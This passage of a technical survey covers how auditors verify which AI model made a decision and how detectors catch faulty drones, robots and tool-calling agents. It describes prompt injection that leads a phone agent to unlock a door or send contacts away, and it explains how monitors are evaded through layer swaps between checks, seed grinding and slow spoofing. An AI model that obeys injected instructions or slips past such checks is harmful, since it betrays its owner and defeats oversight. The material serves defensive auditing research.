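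The execution path of a language model that calls tools reveals only part of what happened. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the loop count would reveal how many tokens it wrote but not which ones. The surrounding agent software does branch, and its path would show that the phone called the function to unlock the door, but not whether the model was following Ana's wishes or a burglar's email. The path might also look normal if someone had replaced the model's weights with others of the same size, so an auditor has to check the model separately.

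False input is a problem for every kind of agent. Someone who holds an ice pack against a temperature sensor changes the reading without touching the software, and PEARTS will correctly prove that the right function produced that reading. A drone that receives fake GPS signals can also fly to the wrong place with valid evidence for every step. Wang and colleagues say ARI's records of important variables and timing can make such an attack easier to detect but cannot confirm it.

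## How can an auditor check which model made the decision?

A neural network's weights are usually stored in their own file, so someone can replace the model without changing the program that runs it. A reseller might install a cheaper model before selling a phone, or a failed update might leave the old version in place. An owner might save memory by choosing a more heavily quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at 16 bits per weight and 4 GB at 4 bits, but the smaller copy may make different decisions.

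This problem already exists for models run on companies' servers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites tests of companies offering Kimi K2, in which some companies' copies were only 61–72% similar to a reference copy in how they called tools.

An attestation report can include a fingerprint of the weights file, but a compromised program could leave the approved file in storage and load another model. The auditor therefore needs evidence that ties the approved weights to a particular output.

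### Why a rerun may give a different answer

The obvious check is to run the logged input through the approved model and compare the outputs. Unfortunately, the right model may not reproduce its own output, because computers round the results of additions and the rounding depends on the order. Many language models use a 16-bit number format called bfloat16, which can represent only even whole numbers between 256 and 512. If a computer rounds to this format after each step, then

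(256 + 1) + 1 gives 256 + 1, which gives 256

256 + (1 + 1) gives 256 + 2, which gives 258.

In the first line, 257 is not available, so the computer rounds it to 256 both times.

A language model adds up enormous quantities of such numbers. Chips split long sums into parts that they add in parallel, and different chips split them differently. On a server, the split can also depend on how many requests the chip is processing at once.

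The resulting errors are tiny and rarely change which token the model picks, but one changed token alters everything that follows. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again mixed with other traffic. The first few hundred tokens often matched, but most answers diverged almost immediately after the first mismatch. In an experiment that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a larger model produced 80 different outputs in 1,000 runs of the same prompt, even though it always chose the highest-scoring token.

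A phone that serves one person doesn't process different users' requests together, so its output probably varies less than a server's. An auditor might be able to reproduce that output exactly on an identical phone with the same software, but probably not on a server. Some small networks on microcontrollers avoid this variation by calculating only in whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. The auditor then only has to use the same rounding rules as the network when scaling results.

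### Running the model in protected hardware

If the whole model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a compromised operating system can't replace the model during a run. This is hard to do on phones because the model takes up so much memory. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama 3 8B, which needs about 8 GB when compressed to 8 bits per weight. Phones have at most 24 GB, so permanently reserving that much protected memory would leave too little for other apps.

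In a simple version of the design, loading the model on demand added 11.6 seconds before the first token. The protected side also could not use the neural processing unit (NPU), a chip that speeds up the model's calculations. Without it, processing a 512-token prompt took 164 seconds.

TZ-LLM loads and decrypts the weights in the order the model uses them, so the first layers can run while later ones are still loading. It also lets the protected side temporarily use the NPU through a small driver of about 1,000 lines of code. The researchers tested it on an Orange Pi, a small Arm computer. The first token arrived 76.1–90.9% sooner than with the simple protected version, and later tokens came 0.9–23.2% faster. Compared with running the model unprotected, the first token took 5.2–28.3% longer and later tokens came 1.3–4.9% more slowly.

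Wang and colleagues built TZ-LLM to stop phone owners from stealing the model's weights, but it doesn't produce evidence for an auditor. For that, the protected program would have to sign a record of the model's fingerprint, the input and the output. One signature per command would add little time to a calculation that takes seconds.

*VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) lets a microcontroller prove which model made a decision. The microcontroller's protected memory holds only tens of kilobytes, too little for most networks, so the network runs in ordinary memory that the root of trust controls. The developer packages the network with the code that reads the sensor. The root of trust checks the package's fingerprint, switches off interrupts and lets the package run. It then signs the identity of the code and model, a counter that prevents reuse of old proofs, and the result.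 The auditor can check the proof without seeing the camera image, which protects the owner's privacy.

This added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, which implies that the whole run took about 1.2 seconds. Interrupts stay off throughout the run, so a drone would need a separate processor for flight control.

Neither design defends against someone who opens the case and attacks the chip.

### Checking a few layers at a time

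An option that uses fewer resources is to run the model in ordinary memory and have a protected checker inspect samples of it. *AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with watermarks. Before the device goes on sale, its maker adjusts the weights of each layer very slightly, so that secret test inputs produce a secret pattern of bits, about 20 per layer on average. The changes hardly affect the model's answers.

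A trusted timer on the device starts a round of checks after every 100 tokens. The device copies a few randomly chosen layers into protected memory, where the checker runs them on the test inputs. If even one bit is wrong, the checker resets the device.

Suppose the model has 32 layers, someone has replaced one of them, and the checker samples 4 layers per round. The chance that a round misses the replaced layer is

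28 ÷ 32 = 0.875.

If each round draws its sample independently, the chance of missing the layer in 35 rounds is

0.875³⁵ ≈ 0.009,

or about 1%. Those 35 rounds cover 3,500 tokens. Replacing more layers makes discovery much faster. With 4 of the 32 replaced, the chance of escaping ten rounds is already below 0.4%, and a completely different model should fail in the first round.

A request to unlock a door might take only 50 tokens, so with 100 tokens between checks, a tampered model could open the door before the next check. More frequent checks would shorten this gap but slow the model down. At the standard setting, checking increased the average time per token by 8–9% on an Arm board with 16 GB of memory.

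Zhang and colleagues also compared their spot checks with running the model in protected memory one segment at a time, which made each token take roughly six to seven times as long. TZ-LLM slows the model much less, which suggests that spot checks no longer have as large a speed advantage, although the two groups used different software and baselines.

AttestLLM has two weaknesses as an audit tool. It relies on the operating system to report which areas of memory hold the model, so malware in the operating system might show the checker the approved layers while running others. The checker also acts only on the device and sends no report, so a remote auditor would need a signed record of each round of checks, including failed ones.

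The watermark also has to survive any legitimate change to the model. When the researchers retrained four layers on a collection of chatbot conversations, all four failed the check. A maker who updates the model therefore has to embed the watermark again, or the device will reject the update.

### Comparing the log with a trusted copy

An auditor who has the approved weights can check the model without special hardware on the device if the comparison allows for rounding errors. Karvonen and colleagues' method relies on how language models pick tokens. The model gives every possible token a score, then the software adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. A starting number, called a seed, determines all the random numbers, so the auditor can reproduce them exactly if the device logs its seed. If the device ran the approved model, its totals should then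 differ from the auditor's only by rounding errors.

For each logged token, the auditor computes

gap = highest total in the reference run − total of the logged token.

Suppose the reference run gives "unlock" a total of 4.35, "ask" 4.30 and "delete" 1.35. If the phone logged "unlock", the gap between the highest total and the logged action's total is zero. If it logged "ask", the gap is 0.05, which rounding might explain. If it logged "delete", the gap is 3, which is hard to explain unless the phone ran a different model or someone altered the log.

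The auditor feeds the logged tokens into the reference model as the text so far, instead of letting it write its own answer, so a mismatch at one token doesn't carry over to later ones. The model can also process all the tokens together, which is typically three to five times faster than generating them. In the tests, more than 98% of tokens from honest runs matched exactly.

Karvonen and colleagues measured detection by AUC, which is 1 when the scores separate honest from altered runs perfectly and 0.5 when they do no better than chance. By averaging the gaps over 300 tokens, they detected compression to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999. Subtler changes, such as compressing the model's short-term memory of the conversation to 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

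All these tests ran on data-centre graphics processors (GPUs). Even there, mixing two types of GPU hid the smallest changes for one of the three models, and a phone's NPU may differ even more from an auditor's server. The approved model on a phone is also often a 4-bit one, so a suspicious change would be from one compressed version to another, which the researchers did not test.

At 50 tokens per command, an agent would need six commands to produce 300 tokens. The method is therefore better at showing that a phone has been running the wrong model all week than at proving which model wrote one short command. In the door case, though, an investigator may care more about whether the approved model would have proposed unlocking the door, and the gaps for that command address this directly. If a compressed model wrote the same tokens the approved model would have written, the swap made no difference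 to that command.

The comparison needs the complete input, the output tokens, the sampling settings and the seed. The device should not be free to choose the seed, because someone who controlled the device could try seeds until the approved model proposed the action they wanted. An outside witness could supply the seed, or the device could derive it from the event number and a key that it committed to earlier. A model that always chooses the highest-scoring token needs no seed.

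The device can also log short fingerprints of the model's internal calculations. Fingerprints from two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression. In the hardest case tested, the fingerprints took 7.25 bytes per token, so a command of 50 tokens would need about 363 bytes. But the fingerprints don't show that the model wrote the text. Someone could write the command by hand, run it through the approved model and log perfect fingerprints.

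#### Making runs repeatable

Deterministic inference is meant to remove the rounding differences instead of allowing for them. The usual method makes the chip add numbers in the same order however many requests it is handling. This can slow the server. When one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, Gond and colleagues found that the server's output fell from 931 to about 415 tokens a second.

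LLM-42 generates tokens at full speed and then replays them in fixed-size blocks, so that the additions are always done in the same order. It releases the tokens that match, and if one differs, it goes back to the last matching token. In more than half of the requests, all the tokens matched.

Gond and colleagues tested LLM-42 only on servers. It could help with agents whose models run in the cloud, since an auditor could ask for an exact rerun on the same kind of machine, but it wouldn't make a phone's NPU and a server's GPU add numbers in the same order.

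### Proving the calculation without revealing the weights

Zero-knowledge proofs are meant for cases where an auditor can't use a trusted copy of the model because the developer refuses to hand over the weights. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights once. For each answer, the prover turns the model's calculation into a huge system of equations and proves that weights matching the fingerprint satisfy those equations. The auditor checks the proof without learning the weights or rerunning the model.

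Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a provable inference prototype. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights. The prover used one H100, a data-centre GPU, and about 290 GB of ordinary memory, and handled about 110 tokens a second. A proof for 1,024 tokens was about 19 MB, and checking it took 17 seconds on a processor running 24 threads.

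Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times the prefill time, the time ordinary server software takes to read the same text. Sending the proof would also be a problem for many edge devices, since a 19 MB proof takes almost two days to send at 1 kbit/s.

Proving a model's run is still hard, even when the model is small enough for a phone. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), proving a 64-token run of a model with 270 million weights took 270 seconds, 60 GB of RAM and another 22 GB of GPU memory. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving a run of only 16 tokens on GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, took 104 seconds on 32 processor threads.

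The phone could send its log to a server that produces the proof later, but that would reveal the owner's emails to the server. The proof would also show only that the approved model gives this output for this input, not that the phone ran the model. Song makes the same point about proofs from cloud providers, which establish that the provider holds a valid record of the calculation but not which machine carried it out.

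#### The cost of exactness

Another limitation of FlashProve that matters for replay is that it proves a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, while most devices use floating-point numbers. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, notes that none of 192 ordinary floating-point replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. Even a phone running the correct model would therefore have to use the whole-number version from the start for FlashProve to prove its commands.

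Several researchers have made proofs faster by giving something up. *Sable* (2026) fixes every rounding step and is 40 to 64 times faster per weight and token than an older system, zkLLM, partly because of a faster GPU, but it doesn't yet hide the weights. Song's system accepts ordinary floating-point runs and checks only random samples of the calculation. At its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in an answer and still pass, even though changing a single token can make an agent unlock a door instead of locking it.

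*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) generates proofs for only a few randomly chosen requests, which slows the server by about 1%. If a provider cheats on 10% of requests and the test detects only 1% of those, auditing about 3,000 requests would still give a 95% chance of catching the provider. This works against a company that swaps models to save money, because it has to cheat often, but it is unlikely to catch a burglar who needs the wrong model to run only once.

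### Which methods work on edge devices?

The tests covered very different hardware. The table lists the main systems.

| System | Hardware in the tests | What a distant auditor gets | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TZ-LLM | small Arm computer | nothing unless someone adds a signed report | first token 5.2–28.3% later, the rest 1.3–4.9% slower |
| VECODI | microcontroller | signed proof of code, model and result | 0.83 ms per run |
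| AttestLLM | Arm board | nothing unless someone adds a signed report | 8–9% more time per token |
| DiFR | data-centre GPUs | a score, from the log and a trusted copy | no extra model run on the device, one pass for the auditor |
| FlashProve | data-centre GPU | proof of about 19 MB | 71–93 times the prefill time |

None of these tests used a learned robot policy. VECODI comes closest, because it proved the result of a network that classifies camera images. A small policy could run the same way if the robot can wait while interrupts are off. TZ-LLM and AttestLLM rely on the layered structure of language models, so they would need changes to work with a robot policy.

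DiFR compares tokens, so it doesn't apply directly to a policy that outputs numbers such as motor speeds. An auditor could instead feed each logged sensor reading to a trusted copy of the policy and measure how far its commands differ from the logged ones. Rounding could plausibly explain a logged speed of 0.501 metres per second if the copy gives 0.500, but not if it gives 0.8. The auditor would first need to measure how much the commands normally vary on the robot's own hardware, and would also need the exact camera images, which many robots don't have room to keep.

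For a phone or a home robot, the most promising approach is probably to run the model in protected hardware that signs each command. The auditor can also use the log as a second source of evidence by comparing it with a reference run. Zero-knowledge proofs are too slow for this today, and they add little for an auditor who is allowed to see the weights.

Even perfect evidence of this kind proves only that the approved model received the stated input and produced the stated output, not that its decision was right. If a burglar's email persuaded the approved model to unlock Ana's door, the phone's proof would still be valid.

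## How well can a drone or robot detect its own abnormal behaviour?

Attestation doesn't reveal a failing sensor or false GPS signals. To detect these during a flight, the drone's software has to keep checking whether its readings and commands make sense.

### Comparing each reading with a prediction

The basic method predicts the next sensor reading from the last one, the drone's speed and the commands to its motors. The measured value minus the predicted one is the residual, and a large residual sets off an alarm. Tufekci and Tunc (2026), in *Context-Aware Operational Security for Autonomous Drones*, give the example of a strong gust that lifts a drone from 100 metres to 105. If the wind persists, the next reading should be about 110 metres, so a reading of 50 suggests an attack or a fault.

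An instant threshold catches jumps like this but misses small errors that persist. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the residuals after subtracting an allowance for normal noise:

new sum = max(0, old sum + residual − allowance).

Suppose a drone is meant to hold an altitude of 100 metres. The instant threshold is 2 metres, the allowance is 0.3 metres, and the sum triggers an alarm when it passes 2 metres.

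| Reading | Measured altitude (m) | Residual (m) | Cumulative sum (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 100.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 100.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 100.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 100.7 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 100.9 | 0.9 | 2.2 (alarm) |

The instant threshold never triggers, because every residual is below 1 metre. The sum triggers at the sixth reading. A single gust that caused a residual of 1.5 metres would add 1.2 to the sum, and four error-free readings would remove it. A second sum with the signs reversed catches readings that are too low.

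An error that stays below the 0.3-metre allowance never accumulates, so it goes undetected however long it lasts. A smaller allowance would catch it, but wind and sensor noise would then cause more false alarms.

### DUDE-IDS, a detector on board a drone

Tufekci and Tunc built a detector called DUDE-IDS for a home-made drone with two computers. A flight controller keeps the aircraft stable, and a more powerful mission computer handles the route and the camera. DUDE-IDS runs on the mission computer and checks the messages the two exchange in MAVLink, a common drone protocol.

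Instead of calculating residuals, it considers each message in the light of what the drone is doing. For this it uses a table of allowed changes of state:

| Current state | Allowed next states |
|---|---|
| Idle | Idle, Arm, Error |
| Arm | Takeoff, Disarm, Error |
| Takeoff | Mission, Error |
| Mission | Land, Error |
| Land | Disarm, Error |
| Disarm | Idle, Error |
| Error | Idle, Mission, Land |

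A command to land during takeoff breaks the table's rules and may come from an attacker. But a false destination sent mid-mission doesn't break them, so the detector also needs to learn what normal message sequences look like.

DUDE-IDS detects attacks with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that carries information forward from one message to the next and learns what to keep. It turns each message into 60 to 80 numbers that encode details such as the message's type, sender, length and command values and the drone's current and previous states. The network has three layers of 50 units. It labels each window of 20 messages as normal or as one of four attacks, then moves the window forward by five messages.

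The researchers carried out all four attacks on the drone. They spoofed GPS by transmitting fake satellite signals from a software-controlled radio. In the man-in-the-middle attack, they sent false coordinates and waypoints during the flight. The replay attack repeated commands and sensor data recorded on another mission, and the denial-of-service attack flooded the drone with commands. The network labelled 98.08% of the test windows correctly, compared with 96.45% for a convolutional network, which detects local patterns and has no such memory.

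The detector ran on two common mission computers, and the Jetson Nano, which has a graphics processor, handled it much more easily.

| | Raspberry Pi 4 | Jetson Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Time to judge one window | 20–25 ms | 8–12 ms |
| Processor cores in use | 3.5 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Average power without the detector | 2.75 W | 3.22 W |
| Average power with the detector, no attack | 5.07 W | 4.24 W |
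| Average power during the flooding attack | 6.02 W | 4.53 W |

The total delay is about a quarter of a second, most of it spent waiting for 20 messages to arrive. On the Raspberry Pi, the detector drew more power than a program that recognises objects in camera images (4.70 W), and it left only half a core for everything else.

Tufekci and Tunc don't report how much memory the detector uses. A network with these dimensions has about 65,000 weights, which take up 260 KB at four bytes each. Either board can easily hold that, though the software that runs the network probably needs far more.

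### How much the 98% figure proves

The data come from one drone in five scenarios (normal flight and the four attacks), with ten runs of each. The total flying time is less than about two hours.

Neighbouring windows share 15 of their 20 messages. The researchers used 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, but they don't say whether they kept whole flights apart. If they didn't, many test windows were almost copies of training windows. One result suggests this may have happened. A version that learned faster got every test window right, but the researchers rejected it because it had probably memorised its training data and would fail on new data. Since such a network can get a perfect score, the test is also weak evidence that the 98% version would work on new data.

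The 98% figure is less impressive given that a program could probably score about 81% by giving every window the same label. An undertrained version of the network reached an accuracy of 80.77% and an F1 of 0.7218, exactly what such a program would score if its label were right 80.77% of the time. The paper doesn't report results for each attack separately, so the network may have missed a rare one completely. It also gives no scores for the simpler methods it lists as comparisons, such as checking the state table alone.

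Even a true accuracy of 98% would produce too many false alarms in flight. The drone sent roughly 75 messages a second, so DUDE-IDS judged about 15 windows a second. At an error rate of 2%, it would misjudge a window about every three seconds. If only a tenth of those errors were false alarms, there would still be nearly two a minute, and real attacks are rare enough that false alarms would far outnumber them. A practical system would have to wait for several suspicious windows in a row before raising an alarm, which would delay detection.

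### After an alarm, with nobody to ask

DUDE-IDS is meant to respond even when the drone has no contact with its operator. It drops the suspect message, creates an alert, and orders the flight controller to change course, return to the launch point, land or shut off communication. Tufekci and Tunc describe these responses but report no tests of them, although each one can make matters worse in the wrong situation.

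| Response | When it helps | When it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the message | an attacker sent it | the alarm is false and the operator sent it |
| Return to the launch point | the drone knows its position | GPS has failed or is false |
| Land immediately | the ground below is clear | the drone is over water, a road or a crowd |
| Shut off communication | an attacker is using the link | the operator is trying to take control |

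Dropping messages wouldn't stop GPS spoofing, because the GPS receiver is connected directly to the flight controller. If a spoofed drone tried to return to its launch point, it could fly where the attacker wants it. The crew on Salisbury Plain checked that their drone was not over a populated area before they ended its flight, and a drone on its own would need a map or a camera to check this. A thief might also set off an alarm on purpose to make a drone land.

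The response should therefore depend on the type of alarm. If the GPS signal looks false, the drone could navigate by its motion sensors and camera until it finds a safe place to land. If only one command looks false, it could ignore that command and continue its mission. Either way, the drone should save the messages that set off the alarm, the detector's label and the response, so that an investigator can tell whether the detector or an attacker caused a manoeuvre.

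### Drift that the autopilot absorbs

An attacker can defeat a residual check by changing a sensor's readings slowly. An autopilot blends each reading into a running estimate of the drone's position and speed and predicts the next reading from that estimate. If the false readings change slowly enough, the estimate follows them and the predictions stay close to the readings.

Suppose an altitude sensor's error grows by 1 centimetre per reading, and the autopilot corrects its estimate by half of each residual. The residual settles at 2 centimetres, where each correction equals the 1 centimetre by which the error grows. After 1,000 readings the altitude estimate is wrong by almost 10 metres, but the residual is still 2 centimetres. Neither the instant threshold nor the cumulative sum from the earlier example would ever set off an alarm.

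Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks*, look for such drift with a separate, simplified model of how the drone moves. At each step, their monitor measures the distance between the state the model predicts and the state the drone reports. It averages these distances over a short window and raises an alarm when

average distance > normal mean + 2.5 × normal standard deviation.

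In 20 normal simulated flights, the mean was 0.016 and the standard deviation 0.006, which puts the alarm threshold at 0.031. When the researchers slowly distorted the motion sensors, the alarm came on average 6.8 seconds before the drone became visibly unstable. At the time of the alarm, the drone was typically less than 12 centimetres off course. When they added small, irregular delays to the control loop, the alarm came 5.1 seconds before visible instability. The monitor raised no false alarms, even during aggressive manoeuvres.

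The paper's introduction describes a longer lead, with an alarm after about 12 seconds and a residual detector reacting only after about 40 seconds, but doesn't explain the difference. All the flights were simulated. A real drone with a heavy parcel or a worn propeller would match the simplified model less well, so the threshold would have to be higher, and a slow enough drift might stay below it.

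### Spoofing a whole swarm at once

Drones in a swarm can check each other by measuring the distances between them by radio and comparing these with the distances their GPS positions imply. This exposes a false position on one drone. But if an attacker shifts every drone's position by the same amount b, the shift cancels out:

(position 1 + b) − (position 2 + b) = position 1 − position 2.

If false satellite signals shift the reported positions of two drones by 10 metres in the same direction, the drones still appear to be the same distance apart. Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, tested this attack in simulation. For shifts of 5 to 20 centimetres a second, a check of the distances between drones did no better than chance. A more elaborate check of the swarm's geometry flagged 1 of 60 attacks, which is below its false alarm rate of 5%. In a simulated swarm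 of eight, the attack pushed the drones about 10 metres off course without setting off any of the autopilots' built-in alarms.

A separate monitor that analysed the residuals in each drone's navigation data over time detected all 20 attacks at every speed tested, but raised a false alarm in one of ten normal flights. The researchers ran it on recorded data rather than during flight. It can reveal that the positions are false but can't supply the true ones.

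Park and Yoo's solution is to give some of the drones a reference that doesn't depend on GPS, such as a camera that recognises landmarks at known locations. With four of the eight drones equipped this way, the swarm could work out every drone's position with a median error of 0.39 metres. The method fails if an attacker controls half of the references.

A very slow attack can still pass, because the references themselves drift. If a reference's error can grow by γ centimetres a second and the attack begins a quarter of the way through the flight, the slowest shift the swarm could detect was about

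2.66γ + 1.3 centimetres a second.

With γ = 1, that comes to about 4 centimetres a second. An attacker who stayed just below this speed for a minute could move the swarm by 2.4 metres unnoticed. Moving a large swarm this uniformly would take several synchronised transmitters, because a single one can precisely shift at most nine drones.

### Robots that fail with healthy sensors

A learned robot policy can fail even when every sensor works and nobody is attacking it. The newest of these policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction such as "put the cube in the bowl" and produce movements. They typically succeed in only 30–60% of attempts at tasks they weren't trained on, according to *SAFE* (2025). In some of its examples, the robot misses the object but continues the placing movement as if holding it. Detecting unfamiliar situations isn't enough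 to identify such failures, because these policies often succeed in those situations.

*SAFE* presents a detector that uses the numbers in the policy's last layer, just before the policy turns them into movements. A small additional neural network, trained on successful and failed attempts at tasks, converts these numbers into a risk score. The training data must show whether each attempt succeeded, but not when a failed attempt began to go wrong. In one version, the network gives each step a value between 0 and 1 and adds up the values, so the score can only rise during an attempt, even a successful one. A fixed threshold would therefore be too strict late in the task or too lenient early on.

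#### Setting the threshold

Conformal prediction sets a threshold that changes over time. It uses successful attempts that played no part in training, called calibration runs. In a simplified version, the designer first works out the average score of successful attempts at each moment, and then finds the largest amount by which each calibration run ever exceeded that average. The threshold is

threshold at time t = average score at time t + margin.

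Suppose there are 19 calibration runs and the designer accepts false alarms in 10% of successful attempts. Rank the runs by their largest excess, from smallest to largest, and the margin is the 18th value. If a new successful attempt is like the calibration runs, its largest excess is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. Only the top two places lie above the margin, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 ÷ 20 = 10%.

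The guarantee covers the whole attempt, however the scores are distributed. But it limits only false alarms, not missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Lower limits also require more successful calibration runs, with at least 99 needed for a limit of 1%.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new attempt is not statistically distinguishable from the calibration runs. Calibrating a robot in a tidy laboratory and then using it in a cluttered kitchen breaks this assumption. SAFE's tests on new tasks also fit the assumption less well, because its threshold came from familiar tasks.

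Across four simulated settings, the better version of SAFE averaged an AUC of 0.78 on new tasks, compared with 0.74 for the best alternative. The designers also tested it on a real robot arm, using 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks. The detector added less than a millisecond to each decision on a desktop graphics processor, and would take longer on a slower computer.

### When the kitchen differs from the laboratory

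In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to prepare SAFE for changed conditions. They add distracting objects to the scene or reword the instruction, let the robot try again, and use the new attempts to train the risk score, set the threshold, or both. They then test the detector under other changes, such as new objects, different lighting and a different starting position.

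A ROC curve plots the share of failures caught against the share of successful attempts that set off a false alarm. ROC-AUC is usually the area under the whole curve, but Rajaprakash and colleagues vary the accepted false alarm rate from 10% to 90% and measure only the area under the part of the curve that these settings produce. If the actual false alarm rate ranged from 0.1 to 0.6 and the detector caught 80% of failures throughout, the area would be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A program that always predicts failure produces a single point, so its area is 0. Values below 0.5 in their table therefore don't mean that a detector is worse than chance, and the table's values can't be compared with SAFE's 0.78.

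Each table cell lists F1, averaged over the same settings, and then this partial area. OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀-FAST are robot policies.

| Method | π₀, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π₀, real robot | π₀-FAST, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.53 / 0 | 0.83 / 0 | 0.73 / 0 | 0.77 / 0 |
| SAFE | 0.71 / 0.33 | 0.86 / 0.59 | 0.41 / 0.26 | 0.75 / 0.55 |
| New attempts in training only | 0.75 / 0.43 | 0.87 / 0.65 | 0.58 / 0.26 | 0.81 / 0.66 |
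| New attempts in calibration only | 0.74 / 0.44 | 0.86 / 0.68 | 0.45 / 0.34 | 0.75 / 0.66 |
| SAFECAST (both) | 0.75 / 0.45 | 0.87 / 0.80 | 0.54 / 0.38 | 0.81 / 0.67 |

SAFECAST improves on SAFE in every column. But with π₀ on the real robot, always predicting failure gives an F1 of 0.73, well above SAFE's 0.41 and SAFECAST's 0.54. This is possible because about 58% of the test attempts failed. Always predicting failure catches every one and is right 58% of the time, so

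F1 = 2 × 0.58 × 1 ÷ (0.58 + 1) ≈ 0.73.

A robot that stopped at every attempt would be useless. F1 doesn't reflect this, but the comparison still shows how many failures the detectors missed. SAFECAST's best single setting reached only 0.67, so averaging over strict and lenient settings doesn't fully explain the low scores.

The small number of real attempts may be part of the problem. For π₀, the original calibration set had 14 successful runs, too few to guarantee a false alarm rate below 1 in 15, and the changed conditions added only nine. Simulation can help. A risk score trained in simulation and calibrated on real attempts reached an F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for one that used only real data.

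However, adding changes in lighting, table surface and grammar generally worked less well than using only the distracting objects and reworded instructions. Rajaprakash and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee when conditions change arbitrarily.

### Other warning signs

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes monitors that don't need examples of failure. They check for inconsistent behaviour and for a lack of progress on the task. One of them, STAC, checks whether a policy's successive plans agree where they overlap. A robot that consistently follows the wrong plan could pass that check, so it helps to measure progress as well.

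*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector that judges the current camera image with a network that predicts the result of the robot's next planned movements, so it can raise an alarm before the robot moves. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without a false alarm. This measure avoids the problem with F1 because always predicting failure scores only 0.5.

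On a real robot, ReAP scored 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking up cubes, while SAFE scored 0.69, 0.89 and 0.68. The prediction added about 14 milliseconds to each of the policy's decisions, and judging the current image took about 10. STAC needed 224 milliseconds, including the policy's own calculations, because it has to generate several plans. These times come from a data-centre graphics processor, so they don't show whether a robot's own computer could run these methods fast enough.

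After an alarm, a robot arm has an easier choice than a drone, because it can usually stop where it is, go back a step or wait for help. Liu and colleagues only recorded the alarms and let the robot continue, so their tests don't show how many failures an automatic stop would have prevented.

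## How well can detectors spot a wrong sequence of tool calls?

A language-model agent on a phone acts by calling software tools, so it has no physical movements that could reveal a mistake. Each call can look ordinary even when the sequence as a whole is wrong.

Suppose Ana asks her phone's agent to send the holiday photos to her sister. The table compares an ordinary run with one in which hidden instructions on a web page have hijacked the agent.

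| Tool call | Ordinary run | Hijacked run |
|---|---|---|
| Read contacts | the sister's number | all 400 contacts |
| Compress a file | the holiday photos | the list of contacts |
| Send a message | to the sister | to an unknown number |

Ana has allowed the agent to use all three tools, and only the combination of calls does harm, so a program that checks each call separately would let both runs through.

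A sequence of tool calls can go wrong without an attacker. *Securing Agentic AI* (Lotfi, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that allocates capacity on a 5G network and gradually lowers the priority of the emergency services. Each change passes its own check, but together they make the network miss a mandatory recovery deadline. According to *PASTABench* (2026), existing guard models typically judge each step independently, and those that analyse the whole run do so afterwards, too late to stop anything.

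### Matching the plan to the task

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trains a small neural network to check both whether a plan suits its task and whether its steps fit together. It works as follows:

1. A small language model turns the task and each step into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. One part of the network reduces the task to 128 numbers.
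3. A second part reads the steps in order and reduces the whole sequence to another 128 numbers.
4. A third part tries to reconstruct the original steps from that summary.

During training, the network minimises

penalty = mismatch + 0.5 × reconstruction error,

where

mismatch = max(0, distance to the task's own plan − distance to another task's plan + 1).

If Ana's request is 0.4 away from its own plan and 1.1 away from a plan for booking a taxi, the mismatch is 0.3. Training reduces this mismatch by moving the right plan closer and the wrong one further away. The network learns which steps normally follow each other from the reconstruction error, because it can rebuild a familiar sequence more accurately than a strange one.

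The network learned from 5,752 normal plans. Advani tested it on other normal plans after GPT-5 had inserted one to three wrong steps, such as a search for new apps in the middle of changing a phone contract. The network's F1 score was 0.88 for plans in everyday language and 0.94 for structured tool calls. On validation data, matching alone scored 0.82, reconstruction alone 0.75, and both together 0.92. Simpler detectors that averaged all the steps into one list of numbers scored at most 0.69, because a single bad step hardly changes the average.

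Detection was less accurate for longer plans. F1 fell from 0.96 for plans of two to five steps to 0.87 for plans of more than ten, because the summary has only 128 numbers however long the plan is.

Advani also tested the detector on two outside collections. It caught 86% of the 3,802 attacks in one and 92% of the 184 failures in the other. Neither collection contains any normal trajectories, so these results don't measure false alarms. On the synthetic test, the published precision and recall imply that the detector flagged roughly 5% of normal plans.

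### Finding the faulty step

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model with 4 billion parameters to identify an agent's first faulty step. At fixed intervals, the model reads the agent's reasoning, actions and observations so far. If it finds an error at step 2, for example, the model stops the agent before step 3 and returns it to its state before the error so it can try again.

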